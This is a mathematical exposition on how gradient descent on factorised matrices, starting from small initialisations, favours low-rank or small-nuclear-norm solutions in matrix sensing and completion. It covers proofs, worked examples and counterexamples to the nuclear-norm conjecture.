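The proof doesn't require the s_i to come from the errors. It holds for any weights that lead to a fit, so the flow could use a different subset of the measurements at each moment. But the surface is curved and a step of finite length leaves it, so step size and momentum can change the solution, unlike in gradient descent on X.

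In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) extended the theorem to UV^T with U and V both starting at αI, and to products of any number L of square factors. The theorem's nuclear-norm result is the same at every depth, but in their experiments deeper products recovered low-rank matrices from fewer entries. They took this as a reason to doubt that the commuting case is typical.

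### Diagonal matrices and the ℓ1 norm

Diagonal matrices commute. If the A_i and the initialisation are diagonal, X stays diagonal with entries x_k = u_k², and the problem becomes least squares over nonnegative vectors x. The nuclear norm of X is then the sum of the entries of x, which is its ℓ1 norm. As the initialisation tends to zero, gradient flow therefore finds a nonnegative solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the usual convex criterion for recovering sparse vectors.

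In this case one can also say what the flow minimises from a start of any size. The explicit solution makes log(x_k/α²) a combination of the k-th diagonal entries of the A_i, with the same weights for every k. This is the first-order condition for minimising

Σ x_k log(x_k) + (2 log(1/α) − 1) Σ x_k

over the nonnegative solutions. As α shrinks, the factor in front of the second sum grows and the ℓ1 norm dominates. At α = 1 the first sum still matters, which accounts for the entries 0.5 and 0.25 in the table.

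For the diagonal case, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* that the limit exists, provided that the equations have a solution and no two coordinates tie to be the next to grow. Each entry in their model is a product of separate parameters, so it can have either sign. The flow minimises the ℓ1 norm when there are two parameters per entry, and a weighted ℓ1 norm when there are three or more. The weights depend on the relative sizes of the starting parameters, however small those are. This difference arises from the time an entry takes to grow. With two parameters the time is proportional to log(1/α) and the starting ratios add only a constant, whereas with three it is proportional to 1/α and the ratios change the factor multiplying 1/α.

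The vector result could naturally generalise to matrices as a bias towards either low rank or small nuclear norm. A matrix has low rank when its list of singular values is sparse, and its nuclear norm is the sum of that list. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) cites the vector case as a reason to expect low rank.

In an example from Arora and colleagues, gradient flow minimises the nuclear norm but not the rank. Let X be a 3 by 3 positive semidefinite matrix, and suppose the measurements require X_11 = X_22 and X_11 = X_33 + 1. Both measurement matrices are diagonal with trace zero, so the flow from α²I keeps the product of the three diagonal entries at α⁶. Combined with the measurements, this gives X_11²(X_11 − 1) = α⁶, so the solution tends to diag(1, 1, 0) as α → 0, with trace 2 and rank 2. The matrix with ones in its upper left 2 by 2 block and zeros elsewhere also fits the measurements and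 has trace 2, but its rank is 1. Other full-rank starts lead to an off-diagonal entry strictly between −1 and 1 in that block, so the rank is still 2.

### Where the proof breaks down

If the matrices don't commute, the explicit solution is wrong, because exp(S) has the derivative (dS/dt) exp(S) only if S commutes with dS/dt. The true solution is a product of many exponentials, one for each short interval of time, and their order matters, so the s_i alone no longer determine X.

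Even the two-by-two example lies outside the theorem. Observing the top left entry corresponds to A_1 = [1 0; 0 0], and observing the off-diagonal entry to a multiple of A_2 = [0 1; 1 0]. Their commutator, A_1A_2 − A_2A_1, is [0 1; −1 0], which generates rotations. A path that alternates between the two measurements can slowly turn the eigenvectors of X, which does not happen when the measurements commute. In symmetric completion, the measurement matrices commute only if no row contains more than one observed entry, which excludes every problem of interest. Random Gaussian measurement matrices almost never commute either.

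Gunasekar and colleagues saw that if the weights can be chosen freely, two measurements are generally enough for a path to approach any positive semidefinite matrix, including those with a large nuclear norm. A proof would therefore have to use the actual errors. They expected these errors to vary smoothly enough that the effect of ordering would become negligible as the initialisation shrank, and their numerical results were consistent with this.

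However, smoothness is not enough. Suppose the weights first add βP to S and then βQ, where P = [1 0; 0 0] and Q = ½[1 1; 1 1]. If order did not matter, the largest eigenvalue of X would be about α² exp(3.41β). It is actually about ½α² exp(4β), which is larger by a factor that grows as α shrinks. Switching gradually from P to Q over a fixed length of time does not change these growth rates. Errors that stay nearly constant for a time of order log(1/α) and then change direction would have the same effect.

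### Three different claims

The conjecture is that gradient flow finds an exact minimiser of the nuclear norm in every problem where the limit exists and fits the data. Li and colleagues later disproved it with a counterexample.

A narrower version of the conjecture covers only measurements that satisfy restricted isometry with a small enough constant. Arora and colleagues regard a 2018 recovery proof by Yuanzhi Li, Tengyu Ma and Hongyang Zhang as settling this case. But here the true matrix M has both the smallest nuclear norm and the lowest rank of any solution, so recovering it does not show that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm rather than the rank. The same applies to the 300-measurement experiment with a rank-2 matrix.

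The weakest claim is that gradient descent tends towards solutions of small nuclear norm. Belabbas defends a version of it, calling the conjecture "mostly true". He argues, partly in outline, for the case where the A_i are positive semidefinite and their sum has one largest eigenvalue and all its other nonzero eigenvalues equal. Numerically, the agreement worsens only slowly outside this case. In the case he argues for, however, some minimiser of the nuclear norm has rank 1, so small norm and low rank again coincide.

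Testing whether factored gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm requires too few measurements for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the true matrix. Arora and colleagues ran this test by completing random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, both methods found the true matrix. With fewer, factored descent produced a matrix with a larger nuclear norm than the minimiser but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter. Dividing the initialisation size by two and by four strengthened the two-factor product's preference for low rank. If the gap in nuclear norm came only from starting too far from zero, smaller initialisations should have moved the result towards the nuclear-norm minimiser.

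The training method could also tend towards small nuclear norm only because it tends towards low rank. The nuclear norm is at most the square root of the rank times the Frobenius norm, so low-rank matrices have a fairly small nuclear norm among matrices of similar Frobenius norm.

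## How gradient descent from a small start raises the rank one step at a time

When gradient descent starts from small factors, their product first grows along one direction and stays close to a rank-1 matrix for a while. If no rank-1 matrix fits the data, the product then grows along a second direction, and later perhaps a third. This sequence helps explain why the result often has low rank, and it lets us calculate how small the initial factors have to be.

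### Power iteration near zero

Take the symmetric product X = UU^T again. While X is tiny, its measurements are negligible next to b, so the error matrix G stays close to −B, where

B = Σ_i b_i A_i.

The flow dU/dt = −GU is then nearly dU/dt = BU, whose solution is U(t) = exp(tB) U(0). Let B have eigenvalues μ_1 > μ_2 ≥ … with eigenvectors v_1, v_2, …. The part of U along v_i grows by the factor exp(μ_i t).

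Li and colleagues describe this as a continuous form of power iteration, the standard method of finding a top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The part along v_1 outgrows the part along v_2 by a factor exp((μ_1 − μ_2)t), so U gets closer to rank 1 the longer this phase lasts. The phase ends when X is large enough to change the errors noticeably, which takes longer from a smaller start.

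### One eigenvalue after another

To see what happens after this phase, suppose that we observe every entry of a positive semidefinite M. Then B = M and G = X − M. Start from U = αI, so that the product starts at εI with ε = α². In the eigenvectors of M, X begins diagonal and stays diagonal, and each diagonal entry x follows its own equation,

dx/dt = 2x(μ − x),

where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue of M. This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth, and its solution is

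x(t) = μ / (1 + (μ/ε − 1) exp(−2μt)).

The entry grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at μ. For small ε, it rises from near zero to near μ around time log(1/ε)/(2μ), so larger eigenvalues appear earlier. With eigenvalues 3 and 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶ (factors of size α = 0.001), the rises occur near t = 2.3 and t = 6.9.

| Time | Entry for μ = 3 | Entry for μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
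| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 |

Between about t = 3 and t = 5, X is nearly the best rank-1 approximation of M.

The same pattern holds for finite step sizes. Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, tracked the effective rank, defined as the nuclear norm divided by the operator norm, for a 200 by 200 matrix with nonzero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. Starting from factors of size 0.01, the effective rank first dropped to 1. It then rose in steps, with plateaus at 1, 1.5 and 1.6, the values for the best rank-1, rank-2 and rank-3 approximations.

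Starting all factors at exactly αI prevents gradient descent from recovering negative eigenvalues. With two factors, the entries u and v along any eigenvector start equal and stay equal, so their product u² can't become negative. Starting one factor at a slightly smaller multiple of the identity allows gradient descent to recover these eigenvalues. Along a negative eigenvalue's direction, the product then approaches zero, stays near zero until one factor's entry changes sign, and then reaches the correct value.

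If M has an eigenvalue of zero, the equation becomes dx/dt = −2x², and x shrinks only like 1/(2t). These leftover entries are why extra columns slow convergence. *Direction–Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that the error of overparameterised gradient descent cannot fall faster than order 1/t, as motivation for a different algorithm. A small start limits the error these entries add, because they begin at ε and never exceed it.

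### How small the start must be

We can use the logistic formula to calculate how small ε must be for the low-rank phase to be visible, meaning that at some moment the larger of two eigenvalues has reached 99% of its final value while the smaller is still below 1% of its own. For eigenvalues 3 and 1, ε must be below 6 × 10⁻⁵, which means factors smaller than about 0.008. For eigenvalues 3 and 2.7, ε must be below about 10⁻³⁸ and the factors below 10⁻¹⁹. The required log(1/ε) is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between the eigenvalues.

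In May 2026, Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived a sufficient condition of this kind for gradient descent with two factors and finite steps. The gap between neighbouring eigenvalues again appears in the denominator of an exponent. (One constant in their printed threshold has the wrong sign, which makes the permitted start too large.)

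When a symmetric noise matrix E is added to M, gradient descent eventually fits the noise as well, and ends at the noisy matrix with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. Before that, there is still a period in which the effective rank is close to that of the best rank-j approximation of the clean matrix. The difference is at most 2j‖E‖_op/μ_1, plus an amount that shrinks with a smaller start. The beginning and end of the period shift by amounts roughly proportional to ‖E‖_op, as long as the noise is small compared with the (j + 1)-th eigenvalue.

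In the example with eigenvalues 3 and 1, suppose the noise adds eigenvalues of at most 0.1. Starting from ε = 10⁻⁶, gradient descent does not bring these to half their final values until about t = 58. Stopping between t = 10 and t = 40 therefore gives a matrix very close to rank 2, although its two large eigenvalues and their eigenvectors still contain some error from the noise.

### Greedy low-rank learning

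With incomplete measurements, the directions no longer evolve independently. The best direction to add depends on what the earlier ones have already fitted, and the earlier ones may turn when a new one arrives. Li and colleagues proposed that gradient flow from an infinitesimal start then follows the same path as an explicit algorithm, greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from X = 0, with no columns in U.
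2. Compute the top eigenvector v of −G at the current X. If its eigenvalue is not positive, stop.
3. Otherwise, append a small multiple of v to U as a new column.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns together until it converges, and return to step 2.

Adding a small matrix εvv^T to X changes the loss by about (ε/2) v^T G v, so the loss falls fastest when v is the top eigenvector of −G. The check in step 2 is the earlier test with an extra column of zeros, so the algorithm stops only at a global minimum over all positive semidefinite matrices.

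Earlier greedy methods, such as rank-1 matrix pursuit, add the same kind of direction but then adjust only the weights of the directions chosen so far. Greedy low-rank learning adjusts every column of the factor, so the earlier directions can change too. Li and colleagues compared the methods on a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 with about 25% of the entries observed. Greedy low-rank learning recovered the matrix fully, while rank-1 matrix pursuit, nuclear-norm minimisation and gradient descent from a larger start had difficulty.

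In the two-by-two example, fitted with UU^T and with both off-diagonal entries counted in the loss, B is the matrix of observed entries with a zero in the missing position:

B = [1 2; 2 0].

Its eigenvalues are 2.56 and −1.56, and the top eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.78). The algorithm starts with a small column in this direction. As the column grows, it turns towards (1, 2), which fits the data because 1² = 1 and 1 × 2 = 2. The loss is then zero, so the algorithm stops after one phase with x = 2² = 4.

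### What is proved about the path

The theorem for the first phase requires μ_1 to be positive and strictly larger than μ_2. It considers a family of positive semidefinite starting matrices X_0 that shrink to zero while v_1^T X_0 v_1 remains at least a fixed fraction of ‖X_0‖_F. A random full-rank matrix multiplied by a shrinking number satisfies this. Under these two assumptions, the flow converges to a single path of rank 1, the one that greedy low-rank learning takes in its first phase. One has to shift the clock to compare them, since a smaller start takes longer to leave zero. At any fixed time on the shifted clock, the distance between the two paths is at most a constant times

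‖X_0‖_F^p, where p = (μ_1 − μ_2)/(3μ_1 − μ_2).

The exponent p comes from choosing ρ, the size of X when we stop relying on the linear approximation, to make two errors equal. The first comes from ignoring the nonlinear terms until then. It starts at order ρ² and grows to order ρ by the time X reaches normal size. The second comes from the other directions and is of order (‖X_0‖_F/ρ)^q, where q = (μ_1 − μ_2)/(2μ_1), because the fastest of them grows at the rate μ_1 + μ_2 and the top one at 2μ_1.

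This rate can be very slow. In one of Li and colleagues' completion problems, a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 with about 30% of the entries observed, μ_1 was 6.23 and μ_2 was 5.41. The exponent is then about 0.06, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a start about 10¹⁶ times smaller. In their experiments, gradient descent still came closer to the greedy path as the start shrank. Starting from a rank-1 matrix along v_1 brought it orders of magnitude closer than starting from a full-rank matrix of the same size.

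A second theorem states that the rank-1 path converges if it stays bounded and the loss is analytic, as every squared loss here is. If the path's limit minimises the loss over all positive semidefinite matrices, the endpoint of gradient flow also approaches that limit as the start shrinks. The two-by-two problem meets these conditions. Its only rank-1 critical point other than zero is the completion with x = 4, and Li and colleagues show that the path stays bounded. So the endpoint of gradient flow on UU^T approaches x = 4 as the start shrinks. Applied to a larger completion problem, the same theorem disproves the nuclear-norm conjecture.

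Often no rank-1 matrix fits the data. The flow then approaches the endpoint of the rank-1 path but does not stay there, since at full width every critical point that isn't a global minimum is a saddle, and from a random start gradient flow ends at a saddle with probability zero. The theorem for later phases says that the flow leaves such a point along the top eigenvector of −G, as the greedy algorithm does, under three conditions:

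- The point is a local minimum among matrices of its own rank or lower.
- The top eigenvalue of −G there is strictly larger than the next.
- As the start shrinks, the flow comes arbitrarily close to the point, and its remaining deviation has a positive component along that top eigenvector.

The theorem assumes the last condition, which concerns the path that the earlier phases produce, rather than deriving it from the starting point. Li and colleagues expect the conditions to hold in typical problems but leave a proof to future work. So the first phase is proved outright, but the full sequence depends on these further conditions. Wei and colleagues cite later papers that prove sequential recovery from small random starts in particular settings, including matrix sensing.

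The condition about local minima can fail in practice, as it does in the diagonal example from Arora and colleagues, where the measurements require X_11 = X_22 and X_11 = X_33 + 1. B is diag(1, 0, −1), so greedy low-rank learning begins along the first coordinate and reaches diag(½, 0, 0). The top eigenvector of −G now points along the second coordinate, and the next phase ends at diag(1, 1, 0), which has rank 2. A rank-1 solution exists, with ones in the upper left 2 by 2 block and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm could have lowered the loss and reached this solution by giving its single column a nonzero second entry, but the gradient at diag(½, 0, 0) is zero in that direction. Although greedy low-rank learning tries low ranks first, it searches only locally at each rank, so it doesn't always find the lowest-rank solution.

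Wei and colleagues turned the step-by-step pattern into a faster algorithm for fully observed matrices. It stores the direction and magnitude of a single component separately, finds the leading eigenvector and eigenvalue, and repeats until it has recovered the whole matrix. Their guarantee requires well-separated eigenvalues.

### Depth changes the growth law

Now let X be a product of L square factors. A single number shows the effect of depth. Write x = w^L, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to x. The slope with respect to one factor is g w^{L−1}, so under gradient flow each factor moves at the rate −g w^{L−1}. Moving one factor changes x by w^{L−1} times as much, and there are L factors, so

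dx/dt = −L x^{2−2/L} g.

Arora and colleagues proved that each singular value σ of the product obeys the same law when the factors are balanced, meaning that neighbouring factors satisfy the deep version of the condition U^T U = V^T V. If p and q are the singular vectors belonging to σ,

dσ/dt = −L σ^{2−2/L} ⟨G, pq^T⟩.

The factor in front is 1 when L = 1, so the size of σ does not affect how fast it changes. The factor is 2σ when L = 2 and 3σ^{4/3} when L = 3.

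For a fully observed matrix the law becomes dx/dt = L x^{2−2/L}(μ − x). With two factors, a small entry grows at a relative rate that doesn't depend on its size, so log x rises at the constant rate 2μ. With three factors, the relative rate does depend on size. For the same error μ − x, it is a hundredth as large at x = 10⁻⁶ as at x = 1. While x is small, x^{−1/3} falls at the constant rate μ. Starting from ε = 10⁻⁶, x^{−1/3} has to fall from 100 to about 1, which takes a time of roughly 100/μ.

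The next table compares the two depths for eigenvalues 3 and 1, with the product starting at 10⁻⁶ in both cases.

| | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size of each factor | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time when the larger entry is halfway up | 2.5 | 33 |
| Time when the smaller entry is halfway up | 6.9 | 99 |
| Smaller entry when the larger reaches 99% | 0.00067 | 0.0000034 |

By the time the larger entry has nearly finished growing, the smaller one has grown 670-fold with two factors but only 3.4-fold with three. However, using more than two factors also lengthens the wait before an eigenvalue appears. Chou and colleagues show that this wait grows like log(1/α) for two factors, but like a power of 1/α for three or more.

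### Why deeper products need a less extreme start

When the first phase ends, the second eigenvalue is of order ε^{1−μ_2/μ_1} with two factors. If μ_2 is close to μ_1, the exponent is close to zero and shrinking ε barely helps. With three factors the second eigenvalue is about ε/(1 − μ_2/μ_1)³, which is always proportional to ε. Applying the 99% and 1% criterion from before to both depths gives the largest factors that still produce a clear rank-1 phase:

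| Eigenvalues | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| 3 and 2.7 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.026 |

The effect also remains in the final answer when the data do not determine the matrix. Consider again a single measurement matrix A with eigenvalues a_1 and a_2 = 0.9a_1 and the observed number b = a_1. The lowest possible rank is 1, and the solution of smallest trace has eigenvalues 1 and 0. From a starting product of 10⁻⁸ times the identity, the growth law gives these final eigenvalues:

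| Depth L | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.0000094 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.0000010 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.0000002 |

To get the second eigenvalue down to 0.001 with two factors, the product would have to start at about 10⁻³⁰. With three, about 10⁻⁶ is enough. Going from three factors to ten helps much less than going from two to three, since the second eigenvalue is already proportional to ε with three.

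Li and colleagues proved a version of this for general measurements. They assume that all L ≥ 3 factors start at the same small multiple of the identity, and that the largest eigenvalue of B is positive, strictly larger than the next, and at least as large in absolute value as every other. During the first phase, the flow then follows a rank-1 path, and every eigenvalue of the product beyond the first remains of order ε. Their bound on the distance from the rank-1 path gets weaker with depth, from order ε^{0.27} at L = 3 to ε^{0.17} at L = 4, but the flow may drift from that path and still stay very close to rank 1. They conjecture that the later phases behave the same way, and their experiments support this. Gradient descent passed near the same intermediate points as greedy low-rank learning, and came much closer to them with three or four factors than with two.

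Arora and colleagues compared products of two, three and four full-size factors on the completion problems described earlier, drawing the factors' initial entries from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001. With few observed entries, three and four factors gave much smaller errors than two, and hardly differed from each other. Smaller starts strengthened the tendency towards low rank with two factors but had no visible effect with three or four. Arora and colleagues thought two factors might match the deeper products, but only from starts far smaller than people normally use in deep learning. The calculation above agrees with this when neighbouring eigenvalues are close.

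They also recorded the singular values during training on a rank-5 matrix and on 10,000 MovieLens ratings. With more factors, the singular values stayed near zero for longer and then rose more abruptly.

### When the observed entries do not interact

The growth law for a single singular value is exact, but comparing two of them is harder because their singular vectors rotate during training. When Arora and colleagues argued that the gap between singular values widens with depth, they assumed that the vectors had stopped rotating. Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, point out this limitation and analyse problems in which they can follow the whole training path.

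Shin and Yun's simplest case is a 2 by 2 matrix with only the diagonal observed. With two factors, the top left entry of UV^T depends on the first rows of U and V, and the bottom right entry depends on the second rows. Training therefore splits into two separate problems, and nothing aligns the rows with each other. They call these dynamics decoupled. With three factors, every entry of the product depends on the whole middle factor, so fitting one observed entry also affects the other. They show that with three or more factors, the dynamics are coupled with probability one from a random start with a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, whichever entries are observed.

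The problem becomes solvable if every factor starts at α times a matrix with ones on the diagonal and 1/m elsewhere. Suppose both observed entries equal 1 and m = 10. The product stays symmetric with equal diagonal entries, so its singular vectors stay fixed and the gradient is the same for both singular values. Their sum must end at 2. With two factors, the growth law keeps the ratio of the singular values at its initial value, (11/9)² ≈ 1.49, so they end at 1.20 and 0.80 for every α. With three factors, the law instead keeps the difference between their values of σ^{−1/3} fixed, and this difference is large when the start is small. For α = 0.01, the singular values end at 1.9999 and 0.0001.

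Shin and Yun prove the general version for observed square blocks along the diagonal, with all observed entries equal. For three or more factors and any finite m above 1, the stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared operator norm) tends to 1 as α shrinks. If the factors start at exactly αI, the dynamics decouple at every depth and the rank equals the number of blocks. For this family of starts, their result settles a problem that Govind Menon listed as open in 2024. In 300 trials with random Gaussian starts and random rank-1 matrices, products of two factors again did not reach a low-rank solution from the diagonal entries, while deeper products tended towards rank 1.

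Finding a rank-1 matrix here does not guarantee recovery of the true one. If the observed diagonal entries are both 1, every matrix [1 c; 1/c 1] with nonzero c has rank 1 and fits the data. Gradient descent from the symmetric start converges to c = 1, but the true matrix may have a different c.

### Training again from a finished solution

All these results require a small start, so they do not apply when someone trains on some entries, observes more and continues from the earlier solution. Shin and Yun tested this with a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5. They trained on 2,000 entries, added 1,000 more and trained again, either from the previous factors or from a new small start. With two factors, continuing from the previous solution gave a higher rank and a larger error than starting again. With deeper products, the first round had already found a low-rank solution, and continuing from it did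 much less harm. In neural networks, researchers call this reduced ability to adapt to new data a loss of plasticity.

A 2 by 2 example shows the cause of the failure with two factors. Suppose we first observe only the diagonal entries, both equal to 1. Training from αI ends at the identity matrix. We then observe that the top right entry is 0.1. If the true matrix has rank 1, the missing entry must be 10. Shin and Yun prove that the loss now falls exponentially fast while the stable rank stays above 1.44, and that the missing entry becomes negative. Because the factors are already large, a small change fits the new entry, and gradient flow stops at a nearby solution rather than reaching a rank 1 matrix.

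Kleinman and colleagues reported in 2024 that greater depth worsens the loss of plasticity. They stopped each run after a fixed number of steps, whereas Shin and Yun trained until the loss fell below a threshold. The stopping rule matters because deeper products spend much longer near zero before each new direction appears.

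## Completion problems in which low rank and small norm disagree

Replace the 2s in the two-by-two example with a number R greater than 1:

X = [1 R; R x].

The same calculation as before gives (σ1 + σ2)² = 4R² + (x − 1)² for x up to R², and (x + 1)² for larger x. The nuclear norm is therefore smallest at x = 1, where it equals 2R. The only rank-1 completion has x = R² and nuclear norm R² + 1. For R = 2 the two norms are 4 and 5, but for R = 100 they are 200 and 10,001. Their ratio grows like R/2, so no constant bounds it.

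### The counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture

Fitting X with UU^T cannot test the conjecture that gradient flow from a vanishing start minimises the nuclear norm. Among positive semidefinite completions, x = R² has both the lowest rank and the smallest trace. Li and colleagues instead use a 4 by 4 positive semidefinite matrix with these observed entries:

[? ? 1 R; ? ? R ?; 1 R ? ?; R ? ? ?].

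This is the two-by-two problem in stacked form, with X as the upper right block, so gradient flow on it is the same as gradient flow on UV^T.

In a positive semidefinite matrix, the ith and jth diagonal entries sum to at least twice the (i, j) entry. Here the (1, 4) and (2, 3) entries are both R, so the trace is at least 4R. The completion with x = 1 attains this minimum. The rank-1 completion, vv^T with v = (1, R, 1, R), has trace 2R² + 2. For R = 100 the traces are 400 and 20,002, twice the nuclear norms of the corresponding two-by-two completions.

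The theorem about the first phase, from the previous section, determines which of them the flow finds. The top two eigenvalues of the matrix of observed entries are ½(√(1 + 4R²) + 1) and ½(√(1 + 4R²) − 1). They differ by exactly 1, so the theorem applies, and a flow from a vanishing start follows a path of rank 1 that begins along the top eigenvector. This eigenvector has the form (a, c, a, c), and the path keeps that form. In other words, U and V each consist of the same single column (a, c), which moves according to

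da/dt = a(1 − a²) + c(R − ac) and dc/dt = a(R − ac).

The second rate is zero only if a = 0 or ac = R. If a = 0, the first rate is cR, so c must also be zero. If ac = R, the first rate is a(1 − a²), so a = ±1 and c = ±R. The path can therefore stop only at zero or at the rank-1 completion. It can't return to zero, because the loss falls along the path and is higher at zero than at any later point.

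The path also can't run off to infinity. A falling loss keeps both a and ac bounded. If c became very large, a would have to be small, but c² − a² changes at the rate 2a²(a² − 1), which is negative when a is between 0 and 1. So c stops growing and the path converges to the rank-1 completion. This completion fits the data, so by the second theorem of Li and colleagues, the full flow ends there too as its start shrinks to zero. ∎

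The result covers every starting matrix with a positive component along the top eigenvector, including random factors U and V with two columns each. In the running example, gradient flow on UV^T therefore approaches x = 4, although the smallest nuclear norm is at x = 1. The conjecture is false, and it remains false when weakened to "within a constant factor of the smallest nuclear norm".

This result concerns the limit, which is out of reach in practice for large R. The bound on the distance from the rank-1 path shrinks like a power of the starting size. For R = 2 the exponent is about 0.16, so the product must start about a million times smaller to make the bound ten times smaller. For R = 100 the exponent is about 1/202, and the same improvement requires a start 10²⁰² times smaller.

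### A missing entry that grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, study a problem with no rank-1 solution at all:

X = [w 1; 1 0], with w unobserved.

The determinant is −1 for every w, so every completion has rank 2 and the product of its singular values is 1. At w = 0 both singular values are 1. At w = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01. The completions approach rank 1 as w goes to plus or minus infinity, but the nuclear, Frobenius and operator norms are all smallest at w = 0. Every other norm also grows without limit as |w| does, because all norms on 2 by 2 matrices agree up to constant factors.

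Under gradient flow with balanced factors, the determinant of the product never changes sign, because the growth law for singular values implies that a small singular value shrinks too slowly to reach zero in finite time.

Suppose the determinant starts positive, and write the current product as [w y; z s]. Then ws > yz at all times. Fitting the data pushes y and z towards 1 and s towards 0, so |w| must grow. For instance, once the loss ½((y − 1)² + (z − 1)² + s²) reaches 0.00005, y and z are at least 0.99 and |s| is at most 0.01, so |w| is at least 98. The product also approaches rank 1, because changing s to yz/w would make the determinant zero, and this change is smaller than |s|, which tends to 0.

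If the starting entries are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the determinant starts positive in half of all runs, because flipping the signs in one row changes the sign of the determinant but not the probabilities. Scaling the starting entries down doesn't change the determinant's sign. By the theorem, every norm goes to infinity in the runs that start with a positive determinant if the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss does go to zero for two factors whose product starts at αI, with α at most 1.

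If the determinant is negative, the flow can instead reach the solution of smallest norm. For example, when it starts from U = √α I and V = √α [0 1; 1 0], whose product is α[0 1; 1 0], both diagonal entries stay at zero and the flow ends at w = 0. The same data therefore lead to the smallest norm from one start and to infinite norm from another, however small α is. This can happen because the matrix of observed entries has two equal singular values, a case that the theorem of Li and colleagues excludes.

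Razin and Cohen acknowledge that their example does not formally refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, because the conjecture assumes that the flow has a limit. The example does prove a conjecture based on the work of Arora and colleagues, that there is no single norm that gradient descent minimises in every completion problem.

The argument also works if the observed zero is replaced by another number. In the running example, a positive determinant means x > R². Half of all balanced random starts of any size therefore end with x ≥ R² if they fit the data, and so with a nuclear norm of at least R² + 1. The other half end with x ≤ R². As the start shrinks, x approaches R² in both halves.

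Razin and Cohen ran gradient descent with factorisations of different depths, reducing the step size and the initialisation scale until further reductions made no visible difference. The missing entry grew as the loss fell, including for larger matrices and perturbed observations. All runs at first followed the same curve of missing entry against loss, but each eventually left it, and the missing entry then grew less. Runs with three or more factors left the curve much later than those with two.

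Imbalance between the factors is a partial explanation, because finite steps and independently drawn factors break the exact balance that protects the sign of the determinant. Razin and Cohen prove that their bounds still hold for a certain time, or until the missing entry is large. As the imbalance shrinks, this guaranteed time grows like a power of the inverse of the imbalance for three or more factors, but only like a power of its logarithm for two.

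### Connected and disconnected observations

Bai and colleagues found that whether gradient descent finds a small-norm or a low-rank solution depends largely on the positions of the observed entries. They draw a graph with one vertex for each row and each column that contains an observed entry, and an edge between row i and column j if entry (i, j) is observed. The data are connected if this graph is connected. Equivalently, one can get from any observed entry to any other by stepping between observed entries that share a row or a column.

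The running example is connected because its 1 shares a row with one R and a column with the other. A 2 by 2 matrix with only its diagonal observed is disconnected. Bai and colleagues assume the observed values are nonzero, which excludes Razin and Cohen's problem.

They illustrate the effect with three 3 by 3 problems, each of which adds one observation to the one before. They trained full-size factors from small random starts:

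| Rows of the matrix | Observations | Lowest possible rank | Rank found | Smallest nuclear norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected | 1 | 2 | No |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected, full blocks | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | Connected | 2 | 2 | No |

The second problem has full blocks, meaning that every entry is observed within each connected part of the graph.

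The same pattern appeared in their other tests. They generated 4 by 4 matrices of rank 1 to 3 and observed entries at random positions, about as many as each matrix had degrees of freedom. Gradient descent found the lowest rank when the data were connected and the smallest nuclear norm when they formed disconnected full blocks. With other disconnected data it generally found neither. When they tried every sampling pattern for 3 by 3 matrices, it reached the lowest rank only for the connected ones. Runs on 20 by 20 matrices of rank 2 gave consistent results.

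The error matrix G is zero at unobserved positions. If the data are disconnected, a suitable reordering of the rows and columns makes G block diagonal. Gradient flow then solves a separate problem for each block, as in Shin and Yun's example with only the diagonal observed.

For full blocks, this independence is enough to give the smallest nuclear norm. Let U_p and V_p be the rows belonging to block p. The difference U_p^T U_p − V_p^T V_p stays constant for each block separately, so from a vanishing start every block ends up balanced, and therefore the whole factorisation does too. For balanced factors, the nuclear norm is half the sum of their squared entries. The nuclear norm of the whole matrix is thus the sum of the nuclear norms of its blocks. No matrix with the same blocks can have a smaller one, because the rows of its cheapest factors also factorise each block, at a cost of at least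 that block's nuclear norm. ∎

Bai and colleagues give a longer proof of this result. They assume, as in the conjecture, that the flow converges and that its limit fits the data. They do not require the measurement matrices to commute, so the result covers cases that the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues does not.

In this proof the data fix every entry inside each block, so the norm there cannot vary. A block with a missing entry behaves like a small completion problem of its own. In the first problem of the table, the block [1 2; 3 ?] is connected, and the flow from a small start fills in 6, which gives the block rank 1. The nuclear norm of the whole matrix is then √50 + 5, about 12.1. Filling in 1 instead, with zeros between the blocks, would give 10.

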